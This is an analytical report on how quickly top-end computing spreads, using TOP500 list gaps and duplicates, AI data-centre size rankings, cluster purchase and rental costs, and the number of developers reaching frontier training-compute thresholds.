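According to The Next Platform, China's national laboratories submitted no results to the list for years, even when they ran HPL to check a new machine. LineShine, which TOP500 (2026) describes as "previously unlisted", was the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017. Cozma names two more Chinese exascale systems that remain off the list, Sunway OceanLight and one called CNIS. In November, TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

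Cozma also calls LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years, which is wrong. The June list includes many Chinese commercial clusters installed between 2019 and 2021. China's national centres had stopped submitting, but companies continued for several more years. ServerNews reports that the November list also has a new Chinese commercial entry, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators.

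The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform. The list therefore omits the center's Blue Waters, one of the largest American university machines of the 2010s, which had a peak of about 13 petaflop/s. The center reasonably objected that Linpack is a poor guide to speed on scientific applications.

One missing machine makes almost no difference at the bottom of the list, however fast it is. The 499th and 500th systems had identical scores in June 2026, so adding Blue Waters or OceanLight would not have changed the entry level. Hundreds of machines would have to be missing to change it much. A single missing machine can matter at the top, though. If an unlisted Chinese machine was already faster than 1.102 exaflop/s before June 2022, Frontier was not the world's fastest computer at its debut, and that level of performance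 was first reached earlier than the list shows.

### How many unlisted clusters are fast enough

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI clusters, but the number of chips gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's total of 15 million H100 equivalents, cited by 翁, would make about 205,000 clusters of 73, the smallest size that would qualify for the list. This is an upper limit, because a large part of the total is in very large clusters.

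A better estimate excludes the giant clusters and counts the modest ones that the remaining chips could form. The table is based on an assumed average of 300 H100s per modest cluster, about four times the minimum.

| Share of the total in modest clusters | H100 equivalents | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150,000 | 500 |
| 5% | 750,000 | 2,500 |
| 29% | 4,350,000 | 14,500 |

The last row covers everything that the five largest American cloud companies don't control. A few thousand unlisted clusters seems most plausible, but the number could be anywhere from a few hundred to more than ten thousand.

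Even this range could be too high, for two reasons. Epoch AI counts chips by their performance at AI work, so a newer chip may count as two or more H100s while being slower than one H100 on HPL. And some AI chips, such as those Google designs for itself, aren't built for 64-bit arithmetic. If such chips made up half the total, the numbers in the last column would halve.

The rise in the entry level would depend on the size of the missing clusters. In November 2026 the 100th system ran at 22.74 petaflop/s, the 50th ran at 55.81 petaflop/s, and 27 systems reached at least 100 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews. If 400 unlisted clusters were all faster than the 100th system, adding them would make that system the new 500th. The next table gives the new entry level in three cases and the former number-one machines it would match.

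| Clusters added | New entry level, petaflop/s | H100s in each | Share of the 15 million | Former leaders newly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22.74 | 584 | 1.6% | K computer, Sequoia, Titan |
| 450 | 55.81 | 1,433 | 4.3% | the same three and Tianhe-2 |
| 473 | at least 100 | 2,567 | 8.1% | the same four and Sunway TaihuLight |

So a small fraction of the world's AI hardware would be enough to raise the entry level 8-fold, 20-fold or 35-fold. With Blackwell chips, the shares would be about two and a half times as large, because each chip counts as more than two H100s in the total but is slower on HPL. The share in the middle row would be about 11 percent instead of 4.

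The table shows that enough hardware exists, but whether its owners have arranged it into 450 separate clusters of that size is much less certain. The word "separate" is also ambiguous. A company with 50,000 chips in one building can run HPL on all of them and take one place on the list, or run it on groups of 100 and, going by the June list, take every place below about 360th.

### Splitting one installation into many entries

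Chinese internet firms and their suppliers did roughly that in the 2010s, which is what The Next Platform complained about in 2019.

Some of the resulting entries are probably still on the list. Of the 21 systems from 480th to 500th place in June 2026, ten belonged to a Chinese company identified only as "Service Provider T". Five of its clusters, all installed in 2021, had these core counts:

73,920, 72,960, 72,000, 71,040, 70,080

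Each system has exactly 960 cores (40 processors) fewer than the one before. Three more, including two called ZZ3 and ZZ4, also differ by 40 processors each. Separate computing needs seem unlikely to produce such even steps. The systems look like parts of a larger one, though the list has no information that could confirm this.

The 499th and 500th systems were Lenovo clusters at two unnamed software companies, one in Canada and one in the United States. They had the same number of cores, problem size (n = 4,957,440) and score (2,661.56 teraflop/s). Two independent runs would be very unlikely to agree to six significant figures, so both scores probably came from one measurement.

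Duplicates raise the entry level and shorten the lag, because each one pushes a slower machine off the list. The effect was fairly small, because speeds near the bottom were close together. In June 2019 the 400th system was about 12 percent faster than the 500th. If speeds just below the cut-off were similarly close, removing 100 duplicates would have lowered the entry level by about 11 percent, which is three months of progress at the growth rate of the time. The entry level would then have reached Roadrunner's speed in June 2020 instead of November 2019, making the lag 12 years instead of 11.5.

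Duplicates also affected the growth rate of the entry level, raising it while they were being added and lowering it after that stopped. Suppose 200 duplicates had raised the November 2020 entry level by a quarter, and all of them had gone by November 2026. Without them, growth over those six years would have been 18 percent a year instead of 13.7. Even in this case, which is extreme because some of the duplicates are still on the list, growth would have been far below the 55 percent a year of 2008 to 2018. Changes in duplicate entries can therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown.

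### Why AI chips score poorly on HPL

Even if every AI company submitted its clusters, HPL would undervalue them, especially the newest ones. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has 4,088 Blackwell B200 chips, judging by its core count, and achieves 135.4 petaflop/s, or 33 teraflop/s per chip. That is 15 percent less than an H100 achieves in Eagle, although the H100 is an older chip and Eagle is more than three times as large.

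The reason is the space that 64-bit arithmetic takes up on a chip. Multiplying two numbers in binary means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits (counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store), and a common 16-bit number has 11:

64-bit: 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-digit products
16-bit: 11 × 11 = 121 one-digit products

A 64-bit multiplier needs about 23 times as many of these small steps, and its circuits take up room that could hold 16-bit or 8-bit multipliers. Customers who train neural networks readily choose the smaller multipliers. Nvidia went furthest in this direction with Blackwell Ultra, a version for AI whose 64-bit peak is little more than 1 teraflop/s. Reaching the list's entry level would take more than 2,000 of those chips, compared with 73 H100s.

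The HPL-MxP benchmark gives such chips credit for their low-precision speed. Two Japanese machines in the results from TOP500 show how much the choice of test matters:

| | ABCI 3.0 | CHIE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, worked out from core counts | 3,328 H200 | 4,088 B200 |
| HPL, petaflop/s | 145 | 135 |
| HPL-MxP, petaflop/s | 2,368 | 3,300 |
| HPL-MxP per chip, teraflop/s | 712 | 807 |

ABCI 3.0 is 7 percent faster than CHIE-4 on HPL, but CHIE-4 is 39 percent faster on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4 ranks 21st on the main list and seventh on HPL-MxP. HPL-MxP is closer to AI work, but it can't be used to measure a lag because it has no long series of lists with 500 results each. The Next Platform suggests that mixed-precision methods could recover much of the performance supercomputing has missed out on, though it is unclear how many scientific programs use them.

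Another approach is to build 64-bit arithmetic out of short numbers in software. The method resembles long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a machine that can handle only two digits at a time, split each number in half:

12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000
12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, worth 284,000
34 × 78 = 2,652
total = 7,006,652

Four small multiplications have replaced one large one, and the result is exact. Splitting 53 binary digits into pieces of eight gives seven pieces per number, so a full product takes 7 × 7 = 49 short multiplications. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips do 16-bit arithmetic 121 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, so emulation could be about two and a half times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit hardware, before counting the extra additions and the time spent moving data.

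Emulated arithmetic could be very useful for scientists who have to use chips designed for AI, but it doesn't improve a machine's rank because TOP500's rules exclude it. If the organisers changed that rule, AI clusters would score much better. A jump in the entry level would then partly reflect the new rule, and lags measured across the change would not be comparable with earlier ones.

### How the omissions bias the lag

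The list is useful largely because its rules are strict. Benhari and colleagues acknowledge that it has gaps and almost no independent checks, but they still consider it the most comprehensive and reliable source on high-end computers over the past 30 years. It covers machines from more than 2,800 institutions, all ranked by essentially the same measure. By comparison, Graph500, a ranking based on searching large networks of data, had only 231 systems in November 2023, so it had no 500th place.

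An incomplete list can also give a correct growth rate. If the real 500th-fastest computer had always been twice as fast as the listed one, both would have grown by the same percentage each year. The lag would still be too long, by the amount of time the entry level takes to double. Until 2008 that was about a year, and now it is more than five. The same omission therefore causes a much larger error in the lag today than it did in the 1990s, and more machines are missing now.

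The listed lag of seven to nine years is probably close to the truth for machines that debuted between 1993 and 2004. The list was fairly complete for much of that time, and including any missing systems would shorten the lag by a year at most, unless there were enough of them to more than double the entry level.

The lag in the 2010s is harder to judge because duplicates made it too short by some months, while missing cloud systems made it too long by an unknown amount. For Roadrunner to fit an eight-year lag, the real 500th-fastest computer in June 2016 would have had to be 3.6 times as fast as the listed one. That isn't impossible, given how many servers the cloud companies owned, but nobody has shown it. Duplicates matter more if the question is when 500 different organisations had a machine as fast as Roadrunner, and the listed 11.5 years may then be too short.

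Since about 2020, the listed lag has almost certainly overstated how long hardware takes to spread, probably by many years. Tianhe-1A's listed lag is 15 years, but in November 2020, ten years after its debut, the listed entry level was already about half its speed. If unlisted clusters had made the true entry level twice as high, the lag would have been ten years. It is even more doubtful that the K computer, Sequoia and Titan are still unmatched, because fewer than 500 unlisted clusters of about 600 H100s each would mean that the 500th-fastest computer had already matched them.

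This correction applies to hardware, and 500 clusters can belong to far fewer than 500 owners. It may also fail for the newest machines. As owners replace Hopper chips with successors that have less 64-bit hardware, HPL speeds on a complete list could stagnate or even fall in data centres whose capacity for AI work is growing several-fold.

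## Applying the calculation to AI computing clusters

AI clusters have no official ranking. Their owners rarely submit them to the TOP500, so researchers reconstruct a ranking from press releases, building permits and satellite photographs. This ranking covers far fewer machines and years than the TOP500, but it ranks clusters by their speed at the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. It is good enough to show how long the largest cluster takes to fall to tenth place, but not to hundredth.

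### What the data cover

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 501 AI clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They included a cluster only if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest cluster at the time. By March 2025 a cluster needed about 2,000 H100s to meet that threshold, whereas 73 are enough to enter the TOP500. They measured performance as the combined peak speed of a cluster's chips, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. Based on chip sales, they estimate that their data cover 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster capacity.

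Epoch AI has since retired that dataset and replaced it with one on data centres. The unit is now a site, meaning one or more buildings with a common owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. For most sites, the researchers estimate electrical capacity from permits and photographs of cooling equipment, then work out how many chips that capacity could run. They state the result in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

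Epoch AI's coverage has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it tracked 86 sites with 44 percent, according to its *AI data centers*, and by late November it tracked 99 sites.

### From Summit to Colossus 2

The first four rows below come from Pilz and colleagues and the last from Epoch AI, except for its cost.

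| Date | Largest known cluster or site | H100 equivalents | Power, megawatts | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge | 3,492 | 13 | 0.2 |
| June 2022 | Frontier, Oak Ridge | 14,566 | 40 | 0.6 |
| June 2024 | a Meta cluster | 24,576 | 40 | 0.9 |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 | 300 | 7 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | about 47 |

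SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI. The $47 billion is inferred from the cost per megawatt at another site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or about $38 million per megawatt, which is multiplied here by 1,246 megawatts. A copy of the September data kept by Globaia has the same ratio for sites in Australia, Norway and the United States. The $47 billion includes buildings, while the $7 billion for Colossus covers only hardware. The power figures also differ, because the one for Colossus 2 leaves out cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20 to 50 percent.

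Pilz and colleagues calculated growth rates from the 57 clusters that ranked among the ten largest when they began operating. For the newer period, Epoch AI used only the ten times a site has set a new record since August 2024.

| Growth factor per year | 2019 to March 2025 | Since mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Cost | 1.9 | about 2.3, if cost per megawatt is constant |

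The apparent acceleration may not be real. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random to allow for errors, performance grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year, a range that includes the older figure. Still, the largest sites have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues forecast in 2025. They extrapolated that the leading site would reach 1 million H100 equivalents and 1 gigawatt in June 2027, and Colossus 2 passed both levels at least seven months early.

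Most of this growth comes from spending. Dividing growth in performance by growth in cost gives the yearly gain in price-performance:

2019 to March 2025: 2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3
since mid-2024: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

In both periods, higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in performance on a logarithmic scale, compared with 13 percent between ASCI Red and El Capitan. AI companies have reached growth rates that the TOP500 never sustained, mainly by buying more hardware. The pace therefore depends heavily on how long their budgets can keep doubling.

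### Who owns the hardware

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the share of computing performance owned by companies rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The true shift may be larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

Five American cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned about 5 percent.

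The companies that own AI hardware are not always the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but much of that serves cloud customers and older products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI concludes that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

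### How long the tenth-largest site takes to catch up

Epoch AI's June 2026 data give each site's capacity with a date, so we can count how many sites had reached a given size by a given day. The lag here is the time from when a site sets a new size record until five or ten sites, including the record holder, are at least that large.

| Record, H100 equivalents | Site and date | Matched by the fifth site | Matched by the tenth site |
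|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | June 2025, after 10 months | October 2025, after 14 months |
| 200,000 | Colossus 1, February 2025 | October 2025, after 8 months | January 2026, after 11 months |
| 300,000 | Amazon's New Carlisle, June 2025 | April 2026, after 10 months | not by mid-June 2026 |
| 370,000 | Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | April 2026, after 6 months | not by mid-June 2026 |
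| 760,000 | Meta's Prometheus, May 2026 | by late November 2026, within 6 months | not known |

Colossus 1 is listed as Colossus in the earlier table. The last row combines the June data with the late November ranking, in which the fifth-largest site, Fairwater Atlanta, has 769,000 H100 equivalents. That is so close to the record it has to beat that a small error in either estimate could put it below the record.

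So the tenth-largest AI site has taken about a year to match a former leader. In one comparison, the tenth-placed system on the TOP500 took six years. Fugaku debuted at 416 petaflop/s in June 2020, and the tenth-placed system did not match it until June 2026, when two new systems pushed the Swiss machine Alps down to tenth. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Open Systems, 2026) lists Alps at 434.9 petaflop/s.

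The lag formula from the TOP500 gives much the same answer for AI sites. In mid-June 2026 the largest site had 760,000 H100 equivalents and the tenth had 220,000, a gap of 3.5. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculated. If the tenth site grew at the same rate:

T = ln(3.5) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 1.25 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.05 years

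This may already be too fast. Quarterly additions have grown only 2.5-fold a year since a surge in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that continues, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate, and the same gap would then take 16 months to close.

Seven sites had at least New Carlisle's 300,000 by mid-June, and Epoch AI expected three more to reach it by mid-November. One of the three, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, was supposed to open with 990,000, which would have made it the third largest in the world, but it wasn't among the top five in late November. Unless another site took its place, the tenth site to reach 300,000 is late and has taken more than 17 months.

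### Ten sites, five owners

The first ten sites to reach 100,000 H100 equivalents belonged to five companies. Microsoft had three, Oracle had one, and Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI had two each.

(By the way, this also means that a company can "match" itself. Colossus 2 was the tenth site to match Colossus 1.)

The lag is noticeably longer for owners than for sites. Ten sites had reached 100,000 H100 equivalents 14 months after Colossus 1 did, but ten owners probably still had not by mid-June 2026, after 21 months. By then, the data listed nine companies with a site of that size: the five above, Meta, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Alibaba. Alibaba probably doesn't belong on the list, because the September copy lowers its Zhangbei site from 130,000 H100 equivalents to 32,000. A large campus in Malaysia may add another owner, but the data don't list who owns its chips.

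### The 50th and 100th places, and the missing sites

Only about 25 sites in the June data had reached 100,000 H100 equivalents by the middle of that month, too few to fill 50 places, let alone 100. Even if every planned site opened on time, the June list would have only about 40 sites that large by early 2028.

The older dataset has 500 clusters, so it has a 50th and a 100th place, but these are poor guides to world rank. If Pilz and colleagues found between a tenth and a fifth of all clusters, and missed large and small ones equally, the 50th in their data would rank between 250th and 500th in the world. The public version also rounds the size of each Chinese cluster to one significant figure.

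The effect of the missing sites on the lag depends on how many there are. At the end of March 2026, the tracked sites had 5.2 million H100 equivalents, 26 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. But the researchers looked for the largest sites first, so they have probably found much more than 26 percent of the sites with over 100,000 H100 equivalents. The table shows how long it would take to match Colossus 1's first record if they had found all, half or a quarter of these sites.

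| Share of large sites found | Tenth place | 50th place | 100th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 months | over 21 months | over 21 months |
| Half | 10 months | about 21 months | over 21 months |
| A quarter | 6 to 10 months | under 21 months | about 21 months |

The estimate for tenth place is fairly robust. If the data missed half of the large sites, the lag would be only four months shorter, because so many large sites opened in the second half of 2025. The lag for 50th place could be anywhere from under two years to more than three. The scenario in the bottom row is unlikely, because 75 undiscovered sites of at least 100,000 would have to contain half of all the untracked computing power.

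A missing leader has the opposite effect. If another site reached 100,000 before Colossus 1 without public notice, the count should start earlier and every lag in the table would be longer. Epoch AI thinks its list of record holders is probably missing at least one, most likely outside the United States.

Individual estimates can also be badly wrong, as the revision of Alibaba's site shows. For ordinary sites, Epoch AI allows for capacity to be off by a factor of 1.5 and the opening date by six months. A lag of 14 months is therefore uncertain by several months even if no site is missing.

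### Huawei's Horinger site

China's largest sites are a useful test, because export controls limit the chips their owners can buy. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite pictures of rooftop cooling units to estimate how much power four of the campus's buildings could supply to computers. Fan blades blurred by motion and a plume of water vapour suggested which buildings were running. The paper then works out which Huawei chips would have been available to fill the four buildings.

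They estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They know of only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed that. When they wrote, in November 2026, Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Colossus 2's latest figure is higher, which lowers the share to 5.5 percent.

Horinger reached 81,000 in August 2026. The world record had been 80,000 two years earlier, at a Google site in Nebraska, so on the central estimate Huawei's lag was two years. Over its short life, though, Horinger has fallen further behind whichever site was largest at the time:

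| Date | Horinger, H100 equivalents | Largest site, H100 equivalents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 11 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 690,000 | 17 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 14 |
| November 2026 | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 18 |

Huawei more than quadrupled the site in 14 months. One more building was due to open in December and raise the total to 104,000, just above Colossus 1's total in September 2024.

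### When a leading cluster becomes affordable

Rank is a poor guide for an organisation that wants to know when it could have a cluster like Colossus. Its budget matters more. Suppose a cluster costs P today, the organisation has a budget of B, and each dollar buys g times as much computing power every year. After T years the same performance costs P ÷ g^T, and it becomes affordable when that equals B:

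P ÷ g^T = B
T = ln(P ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

This is the lag formula again, with a gap in money instead of speed. For Colossus at $7 billion, a budget of $100 million and a gain of 1.4 a year:

T = ln(70) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 4.25 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 12.6 years

Counting from March 2025, that wait ends in late 2037. Colossus 2's price of about $47 billion is 470 times the budget, which makes the wait 18.3 years. The wait for New Carlisle is 17.4 years, based on Epoch AI's estimate that it cost $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

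If the budget also grows, by a factor b each year, the two kinds of growth multiply:

T = ln(P ÷ B) ÷ ln(g × b)

| Assumptions | Colossus, years | Colossus 2, years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, gain of 1.4 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| $100 million, gain of 1.3 | 16.2 | 23.5 |
| $100 million growing 10% a year, gain of 1.4 | 9.8 | 14.2 |
| $100 million growing 90% a year, gain of 1.4 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| $600 million, gain of 1.4 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
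| $1 billion, gain of 1.4 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The $600 million row roughly matches what the American government paid for El Capitan. A government with the same budget would wait seven years to buy a cluster equivalent to Colossus, about the same wait as under the old TOP500 rule.

Prices are the weakest part of this calculation. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth nine times out of ten, and a factor of three moves the answer by ln(3) ÷ ln(1.4), or 3.3 years. Public buyers also seem to get large discounts, since El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit performance for less than 9 percent of Colossus's estimated price. The gain of 1.4 is shaky too, because it is based on the assumption that every megawatt costs the same, so it measures how much more energy-efficient the chips have become.

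At Oak Ridge's electricity price of a dollar per watt per year, powering Colossus at full load would cost about $300 million a year, so an organisation with $100 million couldn't afford to run it even if it got the cluster for free. But Pilz and colleagues found that the leading clusters became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year. After 12.6 years at that rate, the same performance would need about 7 megawatts.

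### Renting instead of buying

A customer who needs a cluster for three months can rent it instead of paying for its whole working life. At an assumed $2 per H100 per hour, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours, which is enough to run 200,000 chips for ten days or 5,700 for a year.

The affordability formula still works if P is the cost of renting the whole cluster for a set time. The waits below apply if rents for the same performance fall by a factor of 1.4 a year.

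| Rental period | Colossus, cost today | Wait, years | Colossus 2, cost today | Wait, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $288 million | 3.1 | $2.1 billion | 9.1 |
| 90 days | $864 million | 6.4 | $6.4 billion | 12.3 |
| One year | $3.5 billion | 10.6 | $25.8 billion | 16.5 |

Renting for 90 days halves the wait for Colossus. Renting has no advantage for anyone who needs the machine all the time, because two years' rent at this price is as much as the hardware cost.

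The table also assumes that someone will rent out 200,000 chips at once, at the ordinary price, for a single month. Few suppliers have that many, and they may prefer customers who commit for years. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for academic researchers. Companies do rent clusters that were once the world's largest. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI still owns. But Anthropic is another of the world's largest AI developers, so the rental did little to widen access.

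### Matching a past leader and matching the present one

All the waits calculated so far assume a fixed target, such as Colossus as it stood in March 2025. Catching the current leader requires a different calculation, because the leader is also growing.

Suppose the leader's owner increases its spending by a factor s each year. Everyone benefits from the same gain in price-performance, g, so the leader's performance grows by g × s and the follower's by g × b. The follower's share of the leader's performance therefore changes each year by:

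(g × b) ÷ (g × s) = b ÷ s

Improvements in price-performance make it cheaper to match a past leader, but they don't help a buyer catch up with the current one, because the leader benefits equally. To catch up, the buyer's budget has to grow faster than the leader's, and the leaders' costs have been growing by 90 percent a year or more.

The effect is already visible in the cost per H100 equivalent, which is about $50,000 for Colossus and about $32,000 for Colossus 2. The Colossus figure includes about $3 billion added for the building, to make it comparable with those for the newer sites.

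| | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents that $100 million buys | 2,000 | 3,100 |
| As a share of Colossus | 1/100 | 1/64 |
| As a share of the largest site | 1/100 | 1/470 |

Over 20 months, the compute that $100 million could buy grew by more than 50%, narrowing the gap with Colossus at roughly the expected rate. As a share of the largest site's compute, however, it fell by almost 80%.

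Governments are in a similar position. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading public clusters grew 1.9-fold a year and the leading company clusters 2.7-fold. El Capitan has 22 percent of Colossus's performance, so at the public growth rate a government machine would match Colossus after ln(1 ÷ 0.22) ÷ ln(1.9), or 2.4 years, in the summer of 2027. By then the largest company cluster would be about ten times the size of Colossus, and the leading public cluster would have fallen from 22 percent of the largest company cluster's performance to about 10 percent.

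The biggest companies are different because their budgets grow together. The largest site was 1.8 times the size of the fifth-largest in October 2025 and 1.9 times in late November 2026. The fifth-largest site can match each old record within a year and still be about as far behind the new one.

The capacity of the largest site may grow more slowly for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the largest project it now tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 1.8 times the present capacity of Colossus 2 after about a year and a half, which is growth of roughly 50 percent a year instead of 130 percent.

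Money may also become tighter. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate that if growth continued at the old pace, the leading cluster in 2030 would contain $200 billion of hardware and draw 9 gigawatts of power. They expect electricity to be the main obstacle.

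If spending stopped growing everywhere, a follower with a fixed budget would stop falling further behind, but other sites would take longer to match former leaders. Computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. The tenth-largest site would then need four to five years to close a 3.5-fold gap, instead of about one year.

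## How long frontier training compute has stayed with few developers

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model, measured in FLOP. Running a supercomputer for longer doesn't raise its Rmax, which is a rate, but training a model for longer on the same chips increases its training compute. A developer can therefore match an earlier leading model's training compute on a slower cluster than the leader's by training for longer.

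AI developers have matched each other's training compute much faster than supercomputers have matched each other's speed. GPT-4 became the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and ten developers had passed that level within 17 months.

### When developers crossed each threshold

Few developers publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. For a language model the usual rule is:

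training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

When those numbers are secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from benchmark scores. The benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute.

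The table dates each developer by when it released or announced its first model above the threshold. A joint project counts as one developer, and Google and DeepMind count as two until their merger in 2023.

| Threshold, FLOP | First developer | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³, language models only | Google, early 2020 | OpenAI, May 2020 (under 5 months) | Microsoft with Nvidia, October 2021 (about 20 months) | mid-2022 (about two and a half years) |
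| 10²⁵ | OpenAI, March 2023 | Inflection, November 2023 (8 months) | Mistral, February 2024 (11 months) | xAI, August 2024 (17 months) |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | OpenAI, March 2023 | Google, December 2023 (9 months) | Mistral, July 2024 (16 months) | perhaps July 2026 (40 months) |
| 10²⁶ | xAI, February 2025 | perhaps Anthropic, May 2025 (3 months) | not known | not known |

Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Microsoft with Nvidia released models after GPT-3, in that order, according to Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*. DeepMind and Baidu followed in December 2021. Release dates can make a follower look slower than it was. DeepMind had finished its Gopher model by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but published it a year later, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

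The 10²³ row would look very different if it included models that play games. DeepMind first passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017 with two versions of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program (Rahman, Owen and You, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, 2024). Nobody else reached that level until Google published its language model Meena in 2020, a few months before GPT-3, and the tenth developer reached it about five years after DeepMind. Google could certainly have afforded such a run in 2018, so a level of compute can stay with few developers simply because others see no use for it.

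The tenth developer is least certain in the row for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's list of 33 models runs to mid-2025 and has twelve developers above 10²⁵ but eight above 2 × 10²⁵. The most likely candidates for ninth and tenth are Alibaba and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that released very large models in July 2026. Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion of its parameters for each token, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. If each was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen3 was in 2025, training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively. Neither company has published how many tokens it used.

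A slightly lower threshold gives a much earlier date. At 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the tenth developer to reach the threshold is Alibaba, in September 2025, after 30 months. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it is xAI, after 17 months. GPT-4's compute figure is too uncertain to settle which threshold is right, because Epoch AI's label for it allows for an error of up to a factor of ten.

There are too few public estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP to measure a lag. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first model to exceed this threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have been the second, but its training compute could plausibly be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In July 2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, from a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so there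 have probably been larger runs that outsiders can't estimate.

All the measured intervals are far shorter than six to eight years, but falling to tenth place takes much less time than falling to 500th. The nearest equivalent to 500th place comes from counting models at GPT-3's scale. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might be. By May 2025 there were probably at least 324, according to Epoch AI. If the number kept doubling about every 15 months, the 500th arrived in early 2026, a little under six years after GPT-3.

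That is close to the old supercomputer rule. But the count is of models, not developers, and one company can release many models. Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models of that size by April 2024. The 500th developer must therefore come much later than the 500th model.

### A longer run can replace a larger cluster

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the useful speed of each chip and by the length of the run. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. For a model at GPT-4's scale on 2,000 H100s:

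2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

| H100s | Days to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 289 |
| 6,400 | 90 |
| 25,000 | 23 |
| 200,000 | 3 |

Each training run in the table takes about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The smallest cluster has a hundredth of the chips that Colossus had in March 2025. It would rank far below Colossus on the TOP500 however long it ran, but in ten months it would train a model with as much compute as GPT-4 took.

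A follower can match the leader's training compute with a third of the speed by training for three times as long. If its cluster's speed grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that speed 1.2 years (ln(3) ÷ ln(2.5)) before it would reach the leader's full speed.

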